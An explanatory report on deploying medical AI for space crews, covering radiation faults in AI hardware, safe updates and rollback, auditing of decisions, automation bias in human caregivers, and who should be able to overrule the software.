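In *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design*, Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues (2025) put one of Google's AI processors in a proton beam to estimate how often such hardware would make silent errors. It made about one for every 17 rad, a unit of absorbed radiation. In the low Earth orbit they have in mind, the processor would absorb about 150 rad a year behind shielding, causing about nine silent errors a year if it ran constantly. At that rate, a crew that asked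 100 questions a day for three years would get about one corrupted answer in total, if each answer took 30 seconds of computing.

That is far fewer errors than an undamaged model makes because it lacks knowledge. But the estimate doesn't apply to Mars, because crews beyond Earth's magnetic field are exposed to more cosmic radiation, including heavy particles that a proton beam doesn't reproduce. Permanent damage seems less of a concern, because the processor's memory began to malfunction only after 2,000 rad, nearly three times the dose expected in five years.

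A computer's own status checks may not reveal a fault. In *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator* (2026), an image-recognition network in a proton beam gave wrong outputs without signaling an error and at times became unavailable. During faults, the program kept running, and the system log, a limited memory test and the power readings looked normal. A crew would learn more by testing the model on a few stored cases with known answers before relying on it.

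The longest test of an ordinary high-performance computer in space began in 2017, when Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) sent one to the space station. The longest life publicly predicted for it was four days, according to Tech Briefs' *Cutting Edge Computing Goes Spaceborne*. Smith (2021) reports in *On the Edge of the Edge* that it stayed for 657 days and never gave a wrong answer. It had more correctable errors than identical computers on the ground, and running it slowly didn't reduce them. When conditions went outside set limits, its software slowed the machine, then left it idle, then shut it down. A medical computer would have to hand over to a fallback before going idle.

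Storage and the power supply caused more trouble than the processors. Nine of the 20 solid-state drives failed, but the system lost no data because it kept copies. An astronaut's knee once hit the emergency power switch. The computer rebooted four times, and HPE's lead researcher suggested it might need a triple-redundant power supply, according to The Register's *HPE's Eng Lim Goh on spaceborne computers, NASA medals* (2019).

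If drives kept failing at the same rate, about 11 of 20 would fail within 900 days, and probably at most one would still work after ten years. Newer drives may last longer. The successor computer's updated hardware was launched in 2024, and KIOXIA, which made the drives, reported no problems as of October 2025 in *How SSDs Enable Experiments in Space on the ISS*. One of the computer's servers has two drives that hold the same data and two spares.

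### Finding and repairing the damage

Error-correcting memory stores extra bits alongside the data, often eight for every group of 64. Each extra bit records whether a particular subset of the data contains an odd or even number of 1s. If one bit flips, the memory uses the pattern of failed checks to identify it and flip it back. If two bits flip in the same group, the memory can detect the error but not correct it. Computers in space therefore "scrub" their memory, reading all of it at regular intervals to repair single flips before a second bit flips in the same group.

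This protects stored numbers but not the calculations. In the Google test, the processor's core logic and on-chip memory were the parts most prone to sudden errors. One remedy is to run three copies and take the majority answer. If each copy is independently wrong with probability $p$, the chance that at least two are wrong is

$$3p^2(1-p) + p^3$$

which is about 0.03% when $p$ is 1%. Voting needs roughly three times the computing, and *ReaLM* (2025) rates this kind of redundancy as good at detecting faults but inefficient. It also doesn't help if all three copies have learned the same medical error.

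A checksum is cheaper. A language model spends most of its time multiplying tables of weights by lists of numbers, and there is a quick way to check the result. Take this small example:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1 & 2\\ 3 & 4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}5\\ 6\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}17\\ 39\end{pmatrix}$$

The two results add up to 56. The columns of the table add up to 4 and 6, and 4 × 5 + 6 × 6 is also 56. If radiation turned the weight 4 into a 9 after the computer had stored the column sums, the results would add up to 86 instead of 56, so the check would fail. The computer could then reload the weights and repeat the calculation. Huang and colleagues propose using checksums only in the layers where errors do the most harm.

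The studies disagree on which parts of the model are most vulnerable. Chai and colleagues found that the output layer was, while Wen and colleagues found the attention and feed-forward layers more sensitive. This may be partly because their methods differed. Wen and colleagues flipped a fixed share of bits, so larger components received more flips, whereas Chai and colleagues measured how often an error that had reached a component changed the final output.

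*AI Infrastructure in Space* (2026) recommends combining such protections and adjusting them to the faults the computer measures, for example by scrubbing memory more often when radiation rises.

### What Earth can send

Even if it is undamaged, a model that isn't updated after departure contains only the medical knowledge of that time. A crew that had left before doctors reported the suspected neck clot in 2020 would have had no plan for one. But many later advances would be useless on board because they require drugs or scanners the crew wouldn't have. The most valuable updates would be new ways to use supplies already on board, warnings about drug interactions, and software fixes.

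Small updates travel easily. Fernandez (2023), in *Storage in Space Enables and Accelerates Edge of the Edge Computing*, reports that a 5-gigabyte software package took 383 minutes to reach the station's computer, while a 50-kilobyte patch took about two seconds. The estimates by Muller and colleagues for medical files sent from Mars work out at about 39 kilobytes per second. If the link towards Mars were equally fast, updates would take this long to send, plus the signal's travel time:

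| Update | Size | Time to send |
|---|---|---|
| Software patch | 50 kilobytes | About 1 second |
| New guidelines as text | 1 megabyte | 26 seconds |
| Adapter for the existing model | 100 megabytes | 43 minutes |
| Full software package | 5 gigabytes | 36 hours |
| New 24-billion-parameter model | 48 gigabytes | 14 days |

An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes how an existing model behaves. Instead of replacing a table of 5,000 by 5,000 weights (25 million numbers), engineers can send two 5,000-by-8 tables (80,000 numbers in total) that multiply together to give a correction to the whole table. Adapters can change how a model tends to respond, but text guidelines are usually better for delivering new facts because the crew can read them and delete any that are wrong.

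### Testing an update and taking it back

An update can introduce errors as well as fix them. Suppose the old model gets 850 of 1,000 test cases right and the new one gets 880. The new model may have fixed 70 cases and broken 40, and if the 40 include heart attacks, the crew should keep the old version. Engineers on Earth can find many such problems on an identical computer, but they can't copy the current state of the ship's sensors, supplies and records. The crew could therefore install an update in stages:

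1. Check that the file arrived intact and came from the right sender.
2. Install it beside the old version, on separate storage.
3. Run the stored test cases and look at every answer that has changed, especially for emergencies.
4. Run the new version in shadow mode on past and current patients.
5. Switch when nobody is in the middle of treatment, and keep the old version ready.

Passing the tests provides only limited reassurance. If the new version gives no dangerous answers in 300 cases, its true rate of dangerous answers could still be as high as about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

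A separate, simple program should control which version runs, and no update should be able to change that program. *Compressing Onboard Language Models* describes a similar arrangement on the European satellite OPS-SAT, where the main spacecraft monitored an experimental computer and could take back control at any time. Going back to the old version doesn't undo the effects of drugs patients have already taken, so the crew would also have to review everyone treated on the new version's advice.

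### When bodies, drugs and instruments change

*Beyond Low Earth Orbit* (Scott, Antonsen and colleagues, 2021) proposes that software compare each astronaut's measurements with their own past results. Hospital laboratories usually compare patients with a reference range, which covers most healthy people on Earth. The difference matters for creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys remove from the blood. Suppose the normal range is 60 to 110 units and a crew member's usual level is 70. A rise to 105 within a week stays inside the range, but it is a 50% increase, enough for doctors to diagnose an acute kidney injury.

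A person's baseline can also shift. Muscles produce creatinine, so someone who has lost muscle in weightlessness might now have a usual level of 60, and a reading of 90 would now be a warning sign. But if the software keeps updating the baseline to match recent results, it will gradually treat the rising creatinine of a slow kidney disease as normal. It should keep both the pre-launch measurements and a recent baseline, and show the crew when they diverge.

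Training a model on astronauts in advance would help, but there have been few of them. Lemery, Lehnhardt and colleagues (2024), in *Earth Independent Medical Operations (EIMO) Datascope*, name the shortage of suitable data as a challenge. An advantage of a small crew is that software can follow everyone on the same instruments. Whether readings change for one person or for the whole crew gives a clue to the cause.

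| What changes | Likely cause | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| One person's result | Illness or a bad sample | Repeat with a fresh sample |
| Everyone's results on one instrument | The instrument has drifted | Measure something with a known value |
| Everyone's results on several instruments | Cabin air, diet or weightlessness | Compare with cabin sensors and earlier missions |
| Several patients' response to one drug | The drug has lost strength | Test the drug, or use another batch |

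If a thermometer starts to read 0.2°C too high, and each person's readings vary by about 0.3°C from day to day, one reading can't reveal the drift. Six people measured daily for a week provide 42 readings. If the variations are independent, the average of those readings typically varies by only $0.3/\sqrt{42}$, or about 0.05°C, which is small enough to reveal the drift.

If a test shows that a drug has kept 80% of its strength, the crew would need 625 milligrams to get the effect of 500. They shouldn't increase the dose without a test, because if the drug is still at full strength, the larger dose could harm the patient. Some drugs also break down into harmful substances, and a larger dose would contain more of these.

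A fall in diagnostic accuracy is much harder to detect. Suppose the software's accuracy drops from 90% to 70%, and the crew suspects a problem if the software gets at least three of ten confirmed cases wrong. They would miss the drop 38% of the time, and they would get a false alarm 7% of the time if accuracy had not changed. A healthy crew of six might not have ten confirmed cases in the whole mission. Checking instruments and drugs directly would give an earlier warning.

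### Learning from its own diagnoses

A system that keeps learning on board could learn how illness presents in weightlessness, which training on Earth cannot fully cover. But it could also learn from its own diagnoses as if they were confirmed, even when they are wrong.

Suppose half the chest infections in a remote settlement are bacterial and half are viral. The software starts with records of 20 patients, 13 of whom had a bacterial infection, so it estimates that 65% of infections are bacterial. One symptom occurs in 60% of bacterial infections and 40% of viral ones. By Bayes' rule, the software puts the probability of a bacterial infection at 74% for a patient with the symptom and 55% for a patient without it. It therefore diagnoses a bacterial infection in everyone and is right half the time.

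After the software has added 20 of its own diagnoses to the records, they list 33 bacterial infections in 40 patients. For a patient without the symptom, its estimated probability of a bacterial infection has risen from 55% to 76%, although it has received no new evidence. If the crew had confirmed each case with a laboratory test, the records would list 23 bacterial infections instead of 33. The probability for a patient without the symptom would fall to 47%, so the software would correctly start to diagnose viral infections in these patients, and its accuracy would rise to 60%.

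The system should learn only from cases that the crew has confirmed by a method independent of the software. It could also keep an unchanged copy of the original model for comparison. If the two versions' outputs differ more and more often, the learning version may have adapted to local patients or may be becoming less accurate, and the crew should investigate before relying on it.

People on Earth can help check what a system learns while there is a link. In 2024, HPE and NASA jointly trained models on data held on Earth and aboard the space station, according to HPE's *Accelerating space exploration with the Spaceborne Computer*. In this approach, called federated learning, each site typically trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the changes in its weights, which are then added to a shared model. The sites don't have to send medical records, but six astronauts would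 have almost no influence on a model that also learns from thousands of patients on Earth, unless engineers made the astronauts' data count for more.

Continued learning might repair radiation damage to a model's weights. *Shooting Neutrons at Neurons* (2026) used a neutron beam to test a network that communicates in brief pulses, as nerve cells do. The paper suggests that continued learning could remove the need to store three copies of the network's weights, presumably because learning overwrites damaged weights. For a medical model, reloading a clean copy seems safer, since it restores weights that developers have already tested.

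### Frozen, updated or learning?

The best mix of strategies depends on the delay. The comparison below is based on reasoning, since no one has tried these strategies with medical AI over years of delay.

| | Mars (minutes) | Nearest star (years) | Permanent isolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | Ages little in three years and makes a good fallback | Falls decades behind, but its known faults stay the same | Remains the reference for checking later versions |
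| Updates from Earth | The main way to improve | Good for general knowledge, but based on crew data at least 8.5 years old | None |
| Learning on board | Personal baselines, with the rest left to Earth | Needed for local changes, from confirmed cases only | The only way to improve, with no outside check |

On a Mars mission, there is little reason to let the model retrain itself, because engineers on Earth can study the crew's data and send back a tested update within weeks.

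Sending even a small update to a settlement at the nearest star would require a far stronger transmitter than sending it to Mars. Radio signals weaken with the square of the distance, and the star is about 110,000 times as far away as Mars when Mars is 20 light-minutes from Earth. If the data rate fell in proportion to signal strength, equipment that could send a 50-kilobyte patch to Mars in a little over a second would take about 500 years to send it to the star. The settlement should plan for long periods without updates even if Earth is still transmitting.

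### Auditing decisions years later

Experts who can't advise on a patient in time can still find out later whether the software made a mistake. They need a log of the original measurements and images, the time and calibration of each instrument, the version of the model and its instructions, the advice it gave, what the crew did, and how the patient fared. They could not work out where an error began from the final diagnosis alone.

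The experts could then run the same case on an undamaged copy of the same version. If the copy gives different advice, a hardware fault on the ship is a likely cause. If it gives the same wrong advice, the fault is in the model or in what the crew entered. Huang and colleagues made their models always choose the most probable next word so that the same question gave the same answer. A medical system could do this too. The experts would also need a matching computer, because different processors can round numbers differently.

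Each log entry can include a short code calculated from the entry before it. Auditors who hold an earlier copy for comparison can then detect a change to an old entry, because the codes no longer match. At the Mars data rate, sending 1,000 text records of 100 kilobytes each would take about 43 minutes. The crew could keep the images on board until an auditor asked for them.

Auditors should also review a random sample of cases that seemed to go well, since some of those patients may have recovered despite a wrong diagnosis.

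The delay determines how many patients a hidden fault can harm before a correction arrives. If the fault affects one patient a month, a weekly audit of a Mars crew's logs might catch it after the first patient. At the nearest star, about 100 more patients would be affected while the log travelled to Earth and the correction came back. In permanent isolation, the only auditors would be people on board, and if they had learned medicine from the same software, they might share its errors. They would need textbooks and laboratory tests that don't depend on that software.

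## Can the people on site use the system well and notice its mistakes?

Nearly every safeguard described so far depends on the onboard caregiver, who has to enter the findings, read the advice and decide whether to follow it. Designers often count on the caregiver to catch the software's mistakes as well. Experiments on Earth suggest that both doctors and people with no medical training are unreliable at these tasks. They leave out information the software needs, accept wrong advice and ignore correct advice.

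### What gets lost in conversation

Andrew Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford ran a randomised experiment with members of the British public. Each participant read about someone with a medical problem, then had to name conditions that might explain it and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some could consult a language model, while others used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine. When the researchers gave the same cases directly to the models, they named a relevant condition in nearly all of them. Participants who used those models named one in only a minority of cases, and did no better than participants without them.

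Participants often did not give the models necessary details. The models' replies often included a relevant condition that participants left out of their final answers, sometimes because it appeared alongside wrong suggestions. Small differences in wording also affected the advice. Two people described similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain, and one was advised to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

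A medical officer would know more than these participants, and the models date from 2024. But newer models still depend on what the user tells them. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* tested six models on simulated patients. Their accuracy changed by no more than six percentage points when they held a conversation instead of reading the whole case at once, but it fell markedly when the patient's account was biased. A crew member convinced that a chest pain is a pulled muscle may describe it as one.

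Doctors also get less from a model than it can offer. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with a language model scored 76% and those without one scored 74%, while the model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. In *First, do NOHARM* (2025), physicians who used an AI exchanged an average of only 1.8 messages with it and left many of its good recommendations out of their plans. Adding all of the AI's recommendations to the physicians' plans would have produced higher scores than either the physicians' plans or the AI's alone.

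### When the advice is wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, and made 12 of the other 40 wrong.

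| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong. However, real products may be wrong much less often than 12 times in 40, and this affects whether the bias does more harm than good. If people are right with probability $a$ when the advice is right and $b$ when it is wrong, and the advice is wrong with probability $e$, their overall accuracy is

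$$(1-e)\,a + e\,b$$

Suppose the inexperienced radiologists would be right 65% of the time without the AI's suggestions (an invented figure). If 30% of the suggestions were wrong, as in the experiment, their accuracy would be about 62%, so they would do better without the AI. If only 2.3% were wrong, their accuracy would be 78%. The AI would improve their accuracy as long as fewer than about 25% of its suggestions were wrong.

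The 2.3% comes from *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), which reports a trial in which the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings. With its help, pathologists corrected an earlier mistake in 477 readings and changed a correct answer to a wrong one in 32, a ratio of about 15 to 1. A crew might benefit similarly from following the AI in training. If its error rate then rose during the mission because the crew's bodies had changed, the habit of following it could start to harm them.

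Other evidence suggests that a crew would be more prone to this bias than hospital specialists. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, junior and non-specialist staff agree with wrong AI advice more often, and people defer more when an answer is hard to check independently. Explanations don't reliably help, and they can increase trust in a wrong recommendation. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an experiment in which visual explanations did not remove the harm from biased AI advice. A medical officer who can't interpret a scan may also be unable to judge the AI's explanation of it.

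### When the advice is right

Penda Health's clinics in Nairobi are one of the closest large-scale parallels to a crew without a doctor. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year of supervised practice, treat most of the patients. Penda's tool, AI Consult, checks the record in the background as the officer fills it in. A green tick means no concern, and a yellow bell marks advice that the officer may read. A red warning interrupts the officer, who must acknowledge it but can leave the plan unchanged.

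*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared officers with and without AI Consult, which Penda had given to a randomly chosen half of them. The study covered almost 40,000 visits (the paper gives 39,849, but its two groups add up to 39,579). Physicians who didn't know which officers had the tool rated the records of 5,666 visits. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among officers who had it. Even with the tool, they found a treatment error in about 49% of visits, compared with about 57% without it.

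This is good evidence that an AI check can improve decisions, but it has weaknesses. Physicians who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error. The tool also prompted officers to write fuller notes, so some of the improvement may be in the notes rather than the care. OpenAI, which made the model AI Consult used, funded the study and helped write it.

The tool did little at first. During the first month, red warnings were left unresolved about as often when officers could see them as when they were hidden. An infant with low blood oxygen died that month after the tool had recommended oxygen, and it is unclear whether the officer saw the warning. Penda then made the tool faster and more reliable, coached officers individually and showed them how they ranked. The share of visits with an unresolved warning fell to 20% among officers who could see the warnings, compared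 with 40% among those who couldn't. Officers also began to avoid mistakes before the tool could flag them. However, the typical visit took 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later trial at Penda, which randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the AI and enrolled 9,691 patients. Officers with the AI again kept better records and wrote more appropriate treatment plans, but the trial doesn't show that their patients became healthier. Treatment failed within 14 days in 2.2% of patients whose officers had the AI and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the AI, but the data were compatible with anything from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase. With so few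 failures, the trial could have missed a modest benefit.

Experts also reviewed 1,000 of the red warnings in the trial. They judged about 92% safe and appropriate, but officers fully followed only 19.5%. The experts considered 71.6% of the officers' decisions about the warnings unjustified. The officers seem to have ignored good advice more often than they accepted bad advice.

Officers did accept bad advice from an earlier version of the tool. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 of 1,469 records, and officers had adopted at least part of the advice in 67 of those. Follow-up found that no patient was harmed as a result. In 37 of the 115, the AI had failed to mention an important possible diagnosis. To catch that kind of mistake, an officer would need to think of the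 diagnosis independently.

A caregiver who can reject advice makes the system safer only if they reject wrong advice much more readily than right advice. Suppose 92 of 100 recommendations are right, and the caregiver rejects half of the wrong ones and a fifth of the right ones. They avoid four mistakes but discard about 18 good recommendations. If both kinds of error do equal harm, the caregiver must be 11.5 times as likely to reject a wrong recommendation as a right one to break even. In practice the required ratio is lower, because a caregiver who rejects a right recommendation may also have a good plan of their own.

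### A tired friend with little practice

Penda's officers each saw about 400 patients in 11 weeks, whereas a Mars crew might have one medical emergency, or none, in almost three years. The crew's medical officer starts with only brief training, and Levin and colleagues warn that taking on the work Houston now does would add to the officer's mental load and could impair the officer's decisions.

The emergency may also come at the end of a long working day. People who have been awake for 17 hours perform some tasks about as badly as people with a blood alcohol level of 0.05%. A tired caregiver might accept the system's first answer or dismiss an alarm to avoid more work. Researchers have little direct evidence on this for medical AI in space. Cypko, Straube and colleagues note in *Digital Health for Space* that studies have rarely tested whether such systems remain usable under the stresses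 of a mission.

A caregiver who knows the patient well may notice that they are unusually quiet before any sensor detects a problem. But the patient may not want to tell a friend about drinking, a sexual problem or thoughts of suicide, and the caregiver may avoid asking. The caregiver may also want a harmless diagnosis so much that they describe the symptoms in a way that leads the software to one. The crew could reduce this risk by letting the patient answer the software's questions privately, as long as the software shows the caregiver anything urgent.

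If the medical officer falls ill, someone with even less training may have to take over. The officer may want to direct their own care, but a serious infection or low blood oxygen can cause confusion that the patient doesn't notice. The crew should agree beforehand on a simple test, such as counting backwards and naming the date, and on who takes over if the officer fails it. The replacement would need to have used the software before.

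### Think first, then answer questions

Caregivers can limit automation bias by recording their own assessment before they see the software's. If the two disagree, the caregiver has a reason to look again. *AI Consilium* describes a recent trial that tested AI as both a first and a second opinion. With either arrangement, doctors made better diagnoses than with conventional resources, but they were not clearly better than the AI alone. The trial is therefore stronger evidence for giving doctors AI advice than for giving it in any particular order.

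On a ship, the method would work best for problems that the caregiver can partly assess. A medical officer can judge whether someone looks seriously ill, but may have no useful opinion on an unusual heart rhythm. In that case, asking for a diagnosis first would produce a guess that could bias what they enter next. Asking what they have seen and how worried they are would be more useful. In an emergency, the caregiver should skip this step and start treatment.

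The software can also ask questions instead of relying on the user to describe the problem. This would address the first problem in Bean's experiment, where people didn't know which details mattered. The Navy's paper data sheet did something similar for corpsmen, who found it helpful even without the computer. A program can go further by choosing each question based on the last answer. For someone with a headache, it might ask whether the pain began suddenly, then whether the neck is stiff.

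The questions should be about what the user can observe rather than what they conclude. "Can you count to ten in one breath?" gets a more reliable answer than "Are you badly short of breath?" The software should also accept "I don't know" and show which questions remain unanswered, since a caregiver in a hurry may otherwise guess.

Clinicians don't necessarily copy a machine's conclusions when it takes the history. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial of a chatbot used before consultations. An analysis of the doctors' notes could barely distinguish those who had received its help from those who hadn't. But these doctors could form their own view when they met the patient, whereas a caregiver with a few days of training has less expertise to draw on.

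### Guiding an untrained hand

The evidence is more encouraging for ultrasound scans, because software can detect whether the image is improving as the user moves the probe. In a 2021 study led by Akhil Narang, eight nurses with no ultrasound experience scanned the hearts of 240 patients. The software showed them which way to slide, tilt or turn the probe and saved an image when it was good enough. Heart specialists judged nearly all the scans adequate for assessing the size and pumping of the main chamber.

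The nurses had a short introduction and some practice, and they scanned patients on Earth, where weightlessness didn't make them drift apart. Specialists interpreted the images. NASA's tests of guided scans in a simulated mission suggest that the method could work for crews, but a clear image must still be interpreted correctly. If software does this, the medical officer may be unable to tell whether the interpretation is right.

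Invasive procedures such as inserting a chest drain are harder to guide than ultrasound scans because a cut in the wrong place may cause bleeding. Moving an ultrasound probe to the wrong place usually does no harm, so the software can let the user search. Guidance for invasive procedures needs to check the position before each irreversible step and should include an instruction to stop if the landmarks don't match.

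### Training for the day it is needed

Levin and colleagues suggest that crews combine practice sessions and knowledge reviews with just-in-time training, which teaches a skill shortly before someone has to use it. The medical officer in the chest-injury scenario used just-in-time training when he or she practised with a needle and a drain while waiting for advice.

Just-in-time training can't help with a cardiac arrest. A crew needs to be able to give chest compressions and clear a blocked airway without looking anything up, and these skills fade within months. In a randomised trial, Canadian hospital nurses who practised resuscitation every month were far more likely to perform it excellently after a year than those who practised once a year. Planners could schedule regular practice for emergency skills and use just-in-time training for those that can wait.

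| Skill | When to learn it | Practice during the mission |
|---|---|---|
| Chest compressions, opening an airway, stopping heavy bleeding | Before launch | Short sessions every month |
| Releasing trapped air from the chest | Before launch | Regularly, on a model |
| Ultrasound scans | Basics before launch, details when needed | Scans of healthy crewmates |
| Inserting a drain, stitching a deep wound | Basics before launch, full rehearsal when needed | Occasionally, on a model |

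Evidence supports monthly resuscitation practice, but the other intervals and the divisions in the table are a proposal. Practising on healthy crewmates would also give the software a record of what each person's organs normally look like in weightlessness.

### Practising without the machine

Regular help from AI may weaken the skills that people need when it fails. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths during colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. In the examinations that doctors still did without the AI, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, significantly less often than before the centres introduced it.

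This could be a loss of skill, but the study compared different patients at different times and did not assign them at random. Critics pointed out that the centres performed more examinations after the change, and a heavier workload alone might make doctors miss more. The study covered only months, so it can't show whether the effect would last or grow. Crews still have reason to measure their unaided skills instead of assuming they will keep them.

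Penda's officers, by contrast, seem to have learned from AI Consult. One reason may be that it gave feedback after they had made a decision, whereas the colonoscopy software pointed out growths while the doctor was looking for them. The studies differ in too many other ways to establish this as the cause, but this explanation fits the advice to let caregivers think first.

A crew could hold some drills with the software switched off, using paper protocols and the equipment that would still work in a power cut. Other drills could include deliberately wrong advice. Airport security software similarly inserts images of fake weapons into X-ray scans to keep screeners alert and measure what they miss. Medical drills would need a clear label at the start, so that no one suspects that a real warning is a test. They should also include surprising but correct advice, because a crew that learned only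 to distrust the software might ignore it as often as Penda's officers did.

Teaching people how AI fails may help too. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that recent work suggests the benefits are stronger when doctors receive such training. Cypko and colleagues want crews to learn when to challenge a recommendation, for example when a sensor is unreliable.

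### Fitting the screen to the user

A physician and an engineer with first-aid training need different displays. *Combining Systems Engineering With Clinical Approaches*, an abstract on a NASA concept, describes a medical system whose interface adapts to the crew member's training, the situation and the supplies available. A physician might see the possible diagnoses and the evidence for each, while the engineer would see one instruction at a time with a picture. The system is still a design. If the display changes in an emergency, users may not find what they practised with, so the basic layout should stay the same.

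Penda's team found that too many red warnings led officers to ignore them, and that advice came too late once an officer had explained the plan to the patient. Without a green tick, officers waited to see whether a warning was coming. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) suggests that design may do more to prevent unwarranted distrust than unwarranted trust. It compared an AI that works through a case in visible steps with a more conventional reasoning model. Physicians distrusted 5% of the first system's correct outputs and 53% of the second's, but the rates at which they trusted wrong outputs were much closer, at 24% and 27%.

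### What a non-physician can check

A crew can make better use of its caregiver by assigning them checks that don't require a doctor's knowledge. Before an operation, surgical teams already confirm aloud who the patient is and which side of the body to operate on. The software could require similar checks before each treatment.

| Question | Can a non-physician check it? | How, or what to rely on instead |
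|---|---|---|
| Is this the right patient's record? | Yes | Ask the patient to confirm the name and allergies on the screen |
| Is this the right drug and dose? | Mostly | Read the label and expiry date, and compare the dose with a printed limit |
| Is this the correct side of the body? | Usually | Ask the patient and mark the skin before sedation |
| Does the reading make sense? | Sometimes | Look at the patient, check the sensor and repeat the measurement |
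| Is the patient improving? | Often | Compare pulse, breathing and pain with the recorded prediction |
| Has the software overlooked a disease? | Rarely | Further tests, or experts on Earth if there is time |
| Does the scan show what the software claims? | Rarely | A different model, a repeat scan or experts on Earth |
| Is this the best treatment? | Rarely | Protocols and drug rules written by doctors before launch |

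The checks in the upper rows can catch a wrong file, a misplaced decimal point or a loose sensor, but not a wrong diagnosis. Asking caregivers to approve the diagnosis as well would add little protection. Whether they should still be able to overrule the software is a separate question about authority.

Caregivers in a permanently isolated settlement could train for much longer than a Mars crew, and with 1,000 inhabitants to care for, they would see patients regularly. But no experienced doctor would be there to correct them. The settlers would need to bring a large collection of real cases from Earth, with each confirmed diagnosis stored separately from the findings. New caregivers could work through these cases without the software, then compare their answers with the confirmed diagnoses.

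## Who has the last word, and how is scarce treatment shared out?

Five parties could decide how to treat a sick crew member: the patient, the onboard caregiver, the ship's commander, the physicians on Earth and the software. They will sometimes disagree. Each has different knowledge and weaknesses, so one way to avoid a dispute during an emergency is to divide the decisions among them beforehand, as proposed below.

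| Who | Decisions they are best placed to make | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | Whether to accept a treatment and its risks | May be unconscious or confused |
| Onboard caregiver | Whether a treatment still fits the patient's condition | Little training, and may be tired |
| Commander | Who works, and how to share oxygen and power | Has to protect the mission as well as the patient |
| Physicians on Earth | Slow decisions, such as a planned operation | Late or out of contact |
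| Software | Fast, narrow adjustments, such as an insulin dose | Can't answer for the result |

In NASA's slides on its digital assistant, Garcia and colleagues say that when a ship has lost contact with Earth, crew medical officers decide independently, within legal, moral and social limits, and take responsibility for their decisions. Mission control doesn't know what is happening and can't advise. This puts the crew in charge rather than Earth, but the slide doesn't mention the commander, the patient or the software.

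### Should a person always be able to overrule the machine?

If someone mistypes a patient's weight, a dangerous dose can pass every automatic check, but a caregiver looking at the patient may realise it is too large. A software fault can harm one patient after another until someone stops it. And when a patient dies, relatives may want a person to answer for the decision. *American public opinion on artificial intelligence in healthcare* notes that many people want whoever was responsible to feel regret or to have done their best, and that an AI's decision can seem like cold calculation.

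These reasons support letting people overrule the software at any time, but only if they use that power well. In the trial at Penda's clinics, experts considered most of the officers' decisions about the AI's red warnings unjustified. A toxic leak or a fall in cabin oxygen could also impair a whole crew at once without their noticing. Public defibrillators already stop their users from giving a shock that couldn't help.

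Suppose the software chooses correctly between two treatments 90% of the time and the caregiver 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. They disagree when exactly one of them is right, so the share of disagreements in which the software is right is

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.2}{0.9 \times 0.2 + 0.1 \times 0.8} \approx 69\%$$

If low oxygen cuts the caregiver's accuracy to 60%, the share of disagreements in which the software is right rises to 86%. The crew would do better on average by following the software in both cases, but a healthy caregiver would still be right in almost a third of disagreements, which justifies a second look when there is time. The software's 90% accuracy also has to hold for this crew on this ship, and a score from hospital patients wouldn't establish that.

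It therefore seems better to restrict a few dangerous actions than to take away the power to overrule. One person could stop a sedative, but turning off a ventilator or exceeding a dose limit would require two people. NASA (2014) required at least two trained medical officers in every crew, so a second officer would be available unless one was the patient. If an officer seems impaired, a crewmate should decide whether the officer can continue, using a test the crew agreed on before launch. If the software decided, a faulty sensor could lock out a healthy officer.

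The crew should also keep a physical switch that turns the software off. An impaired crew might use it when the software was right, but without it, nobody could stop software that had gone badly wrong.

### One course of antibiotics, three possible patients

Whoever has the last word still needs a way to decide when there isn't enough treatment for everyone. Suppose a ship has one course of a strong antibiotic left. A geologist has a severe infection, and the full course would raise her chance of survival from 30% to 90%. The pilot and the engineer have probably caught the same infection. For them, half a course each, started at the first symptom, would raise the chance of survival from 60% to 95%. (All these figures are invented.)

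Treating the geologist adds 0.60 expected survivors. If the pilot and the engineer each fall ill with probability $q$, keeping the drug for them adds $2 \times 0.35 \times q$, or $0.70q$. Keeping it therefore saves more lives on average when

$$q > \frac{0.60}{0.70} \approx 86\%$$

Instead of maximising expected survivors, the crew could give priority to the worst off, meaning whoever is in the most danger now, or, to protect the mission, to the people most needed to get the ship home.

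| Situation | Most expected survivors | Worst off first | Mission survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geologist ill, 90% chance for each of the others | Keep the drug (0.63 against 0.60) | Treat the geologist | Keep the drug |
| Geologist ill, 50% chance for each of the others | Treat the geologist (0.60 against 0.35) | Treat the geologist | Keep the drug |
| Pilot ill, 90% chance each for the geologist and a biologist | Keep the drug (0.63 against 0.60) | Treat the pilot | Treat the pilot |

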